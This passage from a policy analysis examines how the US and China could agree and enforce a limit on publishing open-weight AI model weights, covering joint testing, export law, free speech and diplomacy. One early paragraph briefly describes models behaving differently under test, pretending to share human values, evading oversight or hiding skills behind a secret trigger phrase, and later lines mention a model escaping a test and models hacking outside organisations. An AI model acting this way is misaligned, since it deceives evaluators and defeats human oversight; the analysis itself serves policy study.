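Loke and Casper argued in The Wire China that open models suit cooperation between countries that have little trust in each other, because researchers can inspect the models without special arrangements.

When a model's weights are public, both sides can examine exactly the same file, so any disagreement has to come from their methods or from chance. Testers can run the model on their own isolated machines, which keeps secret questions away from the developer, and they can run it 100 times without asking permission. A model the size of K3 is too large for most researchers to run themselves, but a government laboratory can run one.

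Access to weights also helps testers deal with models that behave differently during tests. A model might notice signs that a situation is artificial, such as a fake company with no staff, and perform worse or behave better than it would in real use. All the tools in the network's fraud tests were simulated, which Seah and colleagues acknowledge made the tests less realistic. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) mentions reports from American developers of systems that pretended to share human values or got round oversight. A developer could also deliberately train a model to hide a skill unless the user types a secret phrase.

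Someone testing through an API can do little more than vary the questions. With the weights, testers can train the model further on the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure how well it performs. They may not be able to tell whether the training uncovered a hidden skill or taught a new one, but this hardly matters for a release limit, because an attacker could do the same training.

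Even with the weights, nobody can tell whether a model could help make a virus just by reading its trillions of numbers, so testers still have to run experiments and agree on what the results mean. Casper et al. (2026) make a similar point in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, arguing that a science of managing these risks also needs openness about methods and evaluations.

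The more serious limit is that foreign researchers get the weights only when everyone else does, which is too late for a release threshold to stop the release. Low-trust inspection can therefore help the two sides practise joint methods, measure how far open models have come and set the threshold for the next release, but it can't help them decide whether to release the model they are inspecting.

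### Access before release

Joint testing can stop a dangerous release only if testers get access to the model beforehand. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, but they were allies working with a willing company. Joint testing is much riskier between rivals. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint exercises may give the other side special access to the model and the testing systems, and that a participant could compromise either.

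The risk is smaller for an open model that passes the tests, since the developer plans to publish the weights anyway. If Moonshot gave CAISI such a model two weeks early, American companies would gain at most a two-week head start. But if the model failed, Moonshot would have to keep the weights private, and a foreign government would already have a copy of a model that both sides consider too dangerous to share.

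Each side could test the other's models without receiving the weights by sending testers to the developer's country to work on a machine with no network connection. The testers' secret questions would be on the host's equipment, so they would probably bring only questions they were willing to reveal. Alternatively, the developer's own government could run agreed tests while foreign observers watched. The observers would need to know that the model being tested was the one the developer later published. They could easily check this after release using a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights.

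Each government would need to run such tests at home before it could share them. The June executive order asks American developers for up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, but taking part is voluntary. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, including American ones. China's internet regulator requires security assessments before companies offer AI services to the public. Shanghai AI Lab and others test for catastrophic misuse, but it is the regulator that can stop a launch, and catastrophic misuse is not its main concern.

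### Whom each country could send

Asia Society describes the shortage of suitable institutions as a gap between expertise and authority. In both countries, the people who know how to test models usually can't decide what happens to those models.

CAISI is the obvious American participant. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models, and Asia Society considers it the largest pool of such expertise in the US government. But CAISI can't license a model or block its release, and it is politically insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the executive order. But it published assessments of GLM-5.2 and K3 that summer, so the pause was either short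 or did not cover Chinese models.

China's self-described equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad. Singer and colleagues found that its listed address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua University and that its exact relationship with the government is unclear. The association does not test models, but three of its members do: Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Singer and colleagues say the quality of these members' tests is sometimes unclear.

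If CAISI invited CnAISDA to test a model, Beijing would still have to choose which member did the testing. Singer and colleagues think the network structure suits the government because it doesn't have to favor one institution over the others. Shanghai AI Lab looks like the best match, since it has published tests on cyberattacks and biological weapons in a form that foreigners can read. The Beijing Academy would be an awkward choice because it is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Asia Society hopes the official talks will push China to concentrate its testing in fewer institutions with more power.

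For tests of cyber skills alone, China's National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team, which handles computer security incidents, may be a better candidate. In May 2026 it announced a programme of AI cybersecurity tests under the guidance of several government agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*. That backing puts it closer to the authorities than a university network, but Washington could find it hard to accept the team as a partner while American officials are accusing China of hacking American infrastructure.

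China has no clear counterpart to the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Asia Society says China's technical institutes do not seem to have the links with specialist bodies and the police ministry needed to test models in classified conditions. Classified tests of models' weapons-related capabilities would therefore be harder to coordinate than public tests, even if both governments wanted them.

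The last attempt at official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, shows how easily a mismatch can happen, though accounts differ on what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. Asia Society thinks both sides relied on generalists who lacked technical capacity and authority over advanced models. It also says American officials, including CAISI's, have not seriously engaged with China's AI safety researchers outside the talks, even at international meetings that both attended. A first exercise using public tests on a published model would need little from either government beyond permission for its testers to talk to each other, though that would itself be new.

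## How a shared limit could be enforced

If a model failed a test, its developer's government would have to stop the release of its weights, and the other government would need a way to find out if it had not. None of the proposals for a shared limit describes these steps in detail, though both countries already have laws that could support some of them.

### From notification to a decision

A shared limit of 2 trillion parameters would cover, for example, Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* gives its planned size as roughly 3 trillion. Z.ai would notify MOFCOM, which since October has required companies to register before they export listed AI technology. A useful notice would include the model's size and training compute, the planned release date and a digital fingerprint of the weights file. A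 Chinese laboratory would then run the agreed tests and send the results to its American counterpart.

MOFCOM could allow the release, delay it or refuse it. A delay would make sense if Z.ai could remove the dangerous capability, or if software companies needed time to fix flaws that the model could exploit. After a refusal, Z.ai could still sell access through an API, but it would have to protect the weights from theft, because a thief could release them.

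An American developer would have no office to notify, since the testing programme under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary. Washington would need to create a duty to notify, decide which agency rules on each release, and set a deadline for its decision. Without a deadline, the agency could block a release by never answering.

### What the other side could detect

A public release by a known company is easy to spot because the company wants people to notice it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the full weights by 27 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Under a shared limit, CAISI could have downloaded the file on the day it appeared, counted the parameters and compared the fingerprint with the one in Moonshot's notice. Repeating the capability tests would take longer, but would not require inspectors in China or Moonshot's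 permission. A government could therefore hardly hide that it had let a leading company break the limit.

Leaks are harder to interpret. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. If the weights of a Chinese model that had failed its tests appeared online, American officials could not tell whether a thief, a careless employee or the company itself had released them. A company that was refused permission to release a model could arrange a leak instead. The governments could promise to report thefts and share what their investigators found, but the evidence would be on company computers that neither government would want the other to examine.

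Scale makes anonymous uploads hard to police. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary*, and users can give a file any name. The platform could check uploads against a list of fingerprints of refused models, but this would catch only exact copies. It could also hold back very large uploads until it knew who had trained them, since few organisations can train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. A smaller model distilled from a refused one would probably still get through.

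A developer might also alter a model after testing. If Z.ai submitted one version and published another, the fingerprints would differ and American testers would know within hours. A mismatch would not prove bad faith. Developers may have to fix faults just before a launch, so the two governments would have to agree on which changes need a new test. After release, thousands of users may fine-tune the weights, and the developer cannot be held responsible for all their changes. Testers would therefore have to try retraining the model themselves before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

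### American export law and published weights

China's draft catalogue would at least let MOFCOM refuse a licence. The nearest American equivalent is export law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, but that law exempts most of what a release limit would need to cover. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations excludes technology and software that is already published, meaning that the public can get it and is free to pass it on. The Biden administration's rule on model weights kept this exemption. The American law firm WilmerHale notes in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) that the exemption would cover many open models, depending on their licence terms. A developer that forbade users to share the weights might lose the exemption.

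Open weights have escaped controls because nobody can contain them after publication, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest candidate is the period before release, when the developer holds the only copy.

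Commerce can act quickly against a model whose weights are still private. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

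Neither fit a closed model well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere. Also, someone who asks Fable a question and reads the answer never receives the weights, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has exported anything to that person.

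Open release would make it easier for the government to show that someone received the technology, because anyone who downloads the weights plainly has. But it would also give the developer a stronger defense, since the developer could reply that the law exempts published material and that the exemption would mean little if the government could forbid publishing. Commerce would probably have to send its letter before the weights went online, and a court would have to decide whether the exemption protects the act of publishing or only weights that are already public.

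The Biden rule, since rescinded, also covered certain closed weights that foreign companies produced using advanced chips made with American technology, as *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) explains. A similar rule without the exemption for open weights could in theory require Moonshot to get an American licence before publishing a model trained on Nvidia chips. Beijing would almost certainly tell Moonshot to ignore it. Under a shared limit, each government would license its own developers, so Washington would not need to claim authority over Chinese ones.

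### Free speech

Cremean (2025) argues that American courts generally uphold the government's export decisions, though the open-source nature of AI software complicates matters. A ban on publishing weights would test that deference, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and judges are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before speaking. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

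The closest precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export rules on encryption software, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer would argue that the same is true of weights. The government would reply that a programmer can read source code, but nobody can read K3's 2.8 trillion numbers and learn what Moonshot's engineers think. The government's argument seems the better one for most users, who download a model to run it, but it is less convincing for researchers, who study weights directly and publish what they find.

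Protections might resemble those the Supreme Court required in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. A censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court itself if it wanted to keep a film off the screen, and prove its case there. Under similar rules, an agency that wanted to stop a release would have to show a judge that the model was too dangerous, which would be awkward if the evidence came from a classified test.

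The Berman Amendment limits sanctions law by preventing the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". According to Harvard Law Review, a company that sued over the June letter argues that Fable is such material. The argument looks at least as strong for weights that anyone can download.

### Duties on platforms and cloud providers

MacCarthy would address the problem of publication by regulating the companies that distribute models. In July he proposed that platforms host only certified foreign models. In August he wrote that Washington should ban any open model that fails a safety review and enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies. He rejects the objection that only law-abiding users would obey, arguing that people say the same about gun laws, yet governments that ban guns have still made the public safer.

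The comparison works well for ordinary businesses, since a company like Airbnb would not build its customer service on an illegal model, but less well for a hacking group that needs only one copy. China blocks Hugging Face, so Chinese users already get models from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, where an American certification rule would have little effect. Copies also spread through file-sharing networks that no company runs. Once someone has a copy, they can run it without a lasting connection to any provider, as R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes, so there is no intermediary left to regulate.

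MacCarthy accepts that the main difficulty is facilities and companies outside American jurisdiction, and he proposes seeking China's help. The two countries already cooperate against child-abuse networks and online scam centres. If both adopted his rule, Hugging Face and ModelScope would have to remove the same models. Those models would then be much harder to find, though a server in a third country could still offer them.

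Cloud providers are a better place to enforce a limit on the largest models, because most people need rented hardware to run a model like K3. But GLM-5.3, which has strong cyber skills, is small enough that a criminal group could buy the hardware to run it. Stored as compactly as K3, it would take up about 180 gigabytes and fit on three Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost under $100,000 at 2025 prices.

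Cloud companies also cannot easily see what customers run on rented machines. It is easy to check a company that sells access to K3 by name, but not a customer who rents bare computers and loads a renamed file. BIS addressed a similar problem in its *AI Diffusion Rule*. It warned cloud companies that they could be aiding a violation if they helped certain foreign customers train a controlled model that was later exported without a licence, and told them to ask whether the customer intended to export it. A shared limit could extend that duty to customers who rent enough computing power to run a very large model. Even Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues that governments should abandon export controls that don't work, sees a role for companies that provide access to models.

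The hosting rule would need a legal basis too. One possibility that Harvard Law Review discusses is Executive Order 13873, on foreign threats to American information technology. It was a poor fit for the Anthropic letter because it covers imports, but a Chinese model on an American server is much closer to an import. The order relies on emergency economic powers, however, so a host could challenge it under the Berman Amendment.

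In November the administration was considering a milder rule, which would apply to companies that use Chinese models instead of those that host them. American companies would have to state on their websites that they use the models, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. This might discourage some companies, but would not affect anyone who wanted to hide their use.

### Sanctions on developers

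In the autumn of 2026 Washington imposed several penalties and restrictions on Chinese technology companies, none of them for publishing weights. In July, Uren (2026) had written in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List to protect investment in American models. The administration did list an Alibaba subsidiary in November, but for suspected chip smuggling.

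| Measure | Main effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| State Department sanctions on the venture firm MiraclePlus, 19 October | May freeze US assets and restrict banking | Links to a start-up accused of stealing Google's trade secrets |
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek, 20 October | Removes its products from federal civilian systems | Risk that government data reaches China |
| Commerce rule on overseas computing, in force 19 November | Data centres need a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing | Closing a way round the chip controls |
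| Entity List entry for Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, 23 November | Apex needs a licence to buy AI chips | Risk of chip smuggling |

Washington would need new legal grounds to use most of these measures against a company that broke a release limit. The penalties in the State Department case (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, 2026) come from a 2023 law on trade-secret theft, and publishing your own model is not theft. Homeland Security's concern behind the DeepSeek order also fits released weights poorly. It worried that DeepSeek's service sends data to servers in China, which need not happen when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own computers. But the order also covers tools built on DeepSeek's open code, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

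Companies can also challenge such measures. In late October a US judge blocked certain Pentagon restrictions on Alibaba, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, which cites Reuters. Alibaba has said it will also contest the Entity List entry. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* reported that the specific findings behind the entry were unclear.

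Restricting access to computing power is probably the strongest way for the United States to enforce a limit on Chinese developers. Moonshot rents much of its training capacity abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all of that capacity could stretch the gap between major models from six months to a year or more, and estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027, The Business Times reports. Unlike a fine, which comes after a release, a shortage of chips can delay the model itself. But the shortage would delay a model that would pass every test as much as one that would fail. BIS will review data-centre operators' requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), so it could in principle favour operators whose Chinese customers had kept to a shared limit. Restrictions would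 be less effective if Chinese developers learned to train their largest models on Huawei's chips. Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether they can.

China has fewer ways to punish OpenAI or Anthropic. It has approved no American models, and the American companies officially do not serve Chinese users, as MacCarthy notes, so it cannot punish them by cutting off access to its market. It could retaliate in another industry, for example through its controls on rare earths. After the DeepSeek order, China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" without naming any, and urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

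### Suspending the other side's obligations

If one government stopped enforcing the limit, the other could suspend its own obligations. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this for a formal treaty after a material breach. If the limit were only a political statement, either president could abandon it without any legal step.

Threatening to suspend the limit after a violation would work better for Beijing than for Washington. If OpenAI published a model above the threshold, China could let Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai publish theirs, which they would probably be glad to do. If Moonshot broke the limit, Washington could let OpenAI and Anthropic publish their weights, but they mostly prefer to keep them private. Suspension would also increase the number of dangerous models in circulation. A narrower response would let the other side's developers publish only models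 no more capable than the one already released, since withholding those would achieve little by then.

The governments would need to distinguish a company's breach from a state's. If Moonshot posted a model it had been refused permission to release, and Chinese officials removed it from Chinese sites and fined the company, China would have enforced the limit. If China's commerce ministry had approved the release, or ignored it for months, China would have broken the limit. An agreement could give each government a set period, such as 30 days, to act against its own developer. Leaks would need separate rules, or a single anonymous upload could end the agreement.

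### A ban or a notice period

All these penalties come after the weights are out. They can make Moonshot or its rivals more cautious about releasing the next model, because a company has customers, investors and future products to lose. But they cannot recall the copies, and they do little to deter a hacker, a resentful employee or a start-up that is about to run out of money.

A notice period would delay the publication of weights without preventing it. The developer would announce the release a fixed time in advance and give defenders API access until then. Nobody appears to have proposed a formal notice period for the US and China, but American export law has a small precedent. It used to require people who published the source code of strong encryption software to email its web address to BIS and the National Security Agency, though they did not have to wait for a reply. BIS dropped the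 requirement for standard encryption in 2021.

The table compares a ban with a 60-day notice period, using Moonshot's usual six months between major models.

| | Ban above a threshold | 60-day notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | It can never publish the model | It loses about a third of the time before its next model |
| Agreed pass mark | Needed | Not needed if every very large model must give notice |
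| Developer publishes on day 10 | All the protection is lost | Defenders lose 50 days |
| Developer obeys | Weights stay private unless they leak | Weights become public on day 60 |

Compared with a ban, developers would have less reason to break a notice rule, and courts would probably find it easier to accept. It would also make a leak less damaging, because defenders would already be at work. K3 had an informal notice period of 11 days between its launch and the promised release date for its weights. That is enough time to start looking for flaws in important software, but not to install fixes on every hospital's computers.

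A notice period has the same weakness as the 12-month delay, because a defence against a new virus could take far longer to prepare. A limit that relied on notice for cyber skills would therefore still need to let governments block releases over biological ones. They would rarely have to do so if few models failed, but each government would have to be willing to block a release by one of its own leading companies.

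## What the two governments have agreed and done so far

Neither government has promised the other that it would block a release. Since 2024, American and Chinese leaders have agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons, that officials will hold talks on AI, and that the two sides will have a channel for AI incidents. Open-weight models do not appear in any of the published results. Separately, Washington has left open models out of its testing programme, and Beijing has proposed export licences for the weights of the largest models, with automatic approval for open releases.

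| Date | Official step | Result | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | No published agreement | No sign that officials discussed them |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet | Humans control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Absent |
| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | Agreement to start an AI dialogue | On the reported agenda, absent from the announcements |
| September 2026 | First dialogue, then Xi visits Washington | Channel for AI incidents | Absent |
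| 10 November 2026 | Speech by Bessent, for the American side only | Plan to exchange ways of testing models before release | Absent from press reports |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Spoken understanding on military decisions | Absent |

### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

Concordia AI, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks of May 2024 with producing the agreement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi announced that November. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, considers the earlier dialogues failures. Brookings and Tsinghua experts had already agreed on the same principle in February 2024, so the Geneva talks may have added little beyond showing that the two governments could discuss AI at all.

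The nuclear understanding would be hard to extend to open release. It covers only who decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and it applies equally whether the software advising a commander is open or closed. Officials did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

### The Beijing summit

Before Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering regular talks on three risks: AI models behaving unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state actors. Accounts of the report describe the third risk differently. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, refers to attacks through "open-source tools", while Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai refers to large-scale attacks using "open-source frontier models".

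The difference matters because open-source tools could include ordinary hacking software, which has been free to download for decades, whereas frontier models would mean the weights of the most capable AI systems. If the Fudan version is right, this is the closest the open release of model weights has come to the official agenda, but both versions rest on a newspaper report about topics under consideration.

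After the summit, China's foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to set up a dialogue between the governments, but did not describe the dialogue's scope. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, farm goods and rare earths but does not mention AI. Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the meeting's three most important achievements. He said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but Beijing had not endorsed that aim in writing.

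Beijing had suggested that Bessent and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, lead the dialogue, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Neither man's ministry specialises in AI. Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump Xi meeting* reported that analysts thought Beijing was unlikely to accept significant guardrails.

Two Chinese experts, neither speaking for the government, had more modest hopes. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested narrower steps, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Both were on the official agenda by November. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, also favoured exchanges on evaluation, but warned against using AI security to justify restricting open-source models.

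### The first dialogue and the incident channel

Bessent said in May that the AI talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they started about four months later, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), officials held the dialogue during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations, and China's Ministry of Commerce announced it. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised against trading concessions in the AI talks, and holding them during a trade negotiation makes such bargaining more tempting.

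Xi visited from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text of the results. Under the seventh item, the two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side. They are almost identical, but the American one calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use his replacement, "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term, and kept "AI" in its own text. Using different names for the talks is harmless, but the two sides would have much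 less room to keep their own wording in a definition of "dangerous capability".

The agreement included an emergency line and a date for the next meeting, as the Center for American Progress had asked, but not the definition of "genuine security threat" or the joint declaration on publishing safety research that it had also requested. The two governments issued separate statements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

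Nobody has explained publicly when either side should use the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent later said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), but the public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. American officials have complained that China often does not answer an existing military hotline.

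The channel seems better suited to closed models than to open ones. If one of OpenAI's systems escaped from a test, OpenAI would probably notice and could tell Washington, which could warn Beijing. If criminals downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American hospital, the developer would not see their requests, so Beijing would have nothing to report until Washington contacted it. The channel might still help if someone stole the weights of a closed model, because the other side could start repairing vulnerable software before the thief released the weights.

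The wider discussion around the visit also did not cover open weights. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* listed military risks, distillation, chips and regulation as the main points of dispute. In the Oval Office, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The day after the visit, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject. CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion* quotes him as adding that "what they want to do is stop our progress".

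### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent set out American expectations for the next round in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release was the part most relevant to a release limit. He did not say whether he meant open models, closed models or both, and exchanging test methods would not commit either country to withhold a model that failed.

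Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less firmly documented. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included it.

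The Chinese account was more general. Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report that also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding.

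Trump described the results more broadly than Bessent did. He announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026). Yet at the APEC summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks are consistent if he opposes worldwide rules but would accept a deal with Xi. He named no specific guardrail and did not mention publishing weights.

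Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that any AI-based attack comes from them. That is wrong, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer that their own models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Bessent wanted American laboratories to respond to the danger by keeping their lead and supplying the best defences. He did not suggest asking Beijing to limit open release, at least in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

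Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate working session of the AI dialogue in November. The leaders were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected them to discuss the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. No published plan for the meeting included a limit on open weights.

### What Washington has done by itself

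At a closed-door White House meeting on 4 August, officials told companies how the testing programme under Trump's June executive order would work. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that companies can voluntarily submit closed models, and that the unpublished framework states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

Taken literally, that wording protects a model only after its weights are released. The US government could still ask for tests before release under a later rule. But according to Axios, the current framework is for closed models, so it does not clearly cover a company planning an open release.

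The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, defended a light approach. He told a conference in Las Vegas that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models because it depends on companies that want to cooperate with Washington.

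The exemption makes Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods less useful for open release. The American programme gives officials experience in testing closed models before release, while the releases that worry them are mostly Chinese open models. CAISI tests some of these, but only after publication. If Chinese officials asked in the dialogue how Washington vets American open models before publication, American officials would have to say that it leaves the decision to the developer.

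In July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Washington came close to a much harsher policy. Senior officials, including Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, debated sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing a New York Times report, says that the administration backed off after technology companies objected, and focused instead on making American models more competitive. All of these options targeted Chinese companies, and none would have restricted American open models in return.

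By September Bessent was arguing publicly that the United States needed to develop more open models to counter China, according to América TeVé's *Estrategia global de seguridad de IA depende de cooperación EEUU-China*. In November, officials were still discussing the rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Hindustan Times reported that the Treasury and the White House science office wanted to discourage reliance on the models without angering industry or Beijing, and that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

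Congress has also focused on the use of Chinese AI. In 2026, two House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation into American companies that use it. They wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which had built a model for its coding tool Cursor on a version of Kimi. Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure idea but said that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure. Reuters found in September that an American government website was also using a Chinese model, from Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations.

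### What Beijing has done by itself

Chinese officials have discussed restricting open models more directly than American officials have, though mostly as a way to keep technology in China. In the month or so before 8 July, MOFCOM led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the talks. Two of them said the possible limits covered both closed models and more open versions, and might apply only to future models.

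One source said officials had also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal proprietary AI technology. Such a rule would help enforce a shared limit, because the state could punish anyone who leaked weights that a company had withheld as dangerous. Two sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China.

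The clearest Chinese idea for a release threshold came from legal experts at a round table in May. According to Reuters, an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of their proposal, which had three tiers:

- basic open-source tools, for which a developer would only file a notice
- more advanced technology, which would need a security review
- the most sensitive frontier models, which developers could not release publicly or could offer only within China

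The top tier would ban open release, which MOFCOM's October proposal would not do. Reuters did not say how the experts would decide which models belonged in that tier. The experts' proposal is not government policy, but its publication in a court journal suggests that officials considered it respectable enough to discuss.

China was promoting its AI abroad while it discussed limits on access. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Ten days later Moonshot published K3's weights, and there is no sign that officials tried to prevent it.

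Chinese officials have also been more willing to publicly discuss dangers from American closed models than from Chinese open ones. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI threatened China's political and ideological security as well as its computer systems, and he singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In early November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. These could eventually affect open models, but the announcement did not limit releases.

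### Restraint without an agreement

Some Chinese developers had become more cautious by November, even though there was no treaty or final law. Ding and Anderson describe the steps these developers took in a Bloomberg report that month. The table also includes Anthropic for comparison.

| Developer | Model | What it did | Could a user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Ran security reviews and warned organisations about flaws before publishing the weights | The warnings stand, but the model keeps its abilities |
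| Tencent | Hy4, November 2026 | Reduced cyber functions before release | Possibly, by retraining the weights |
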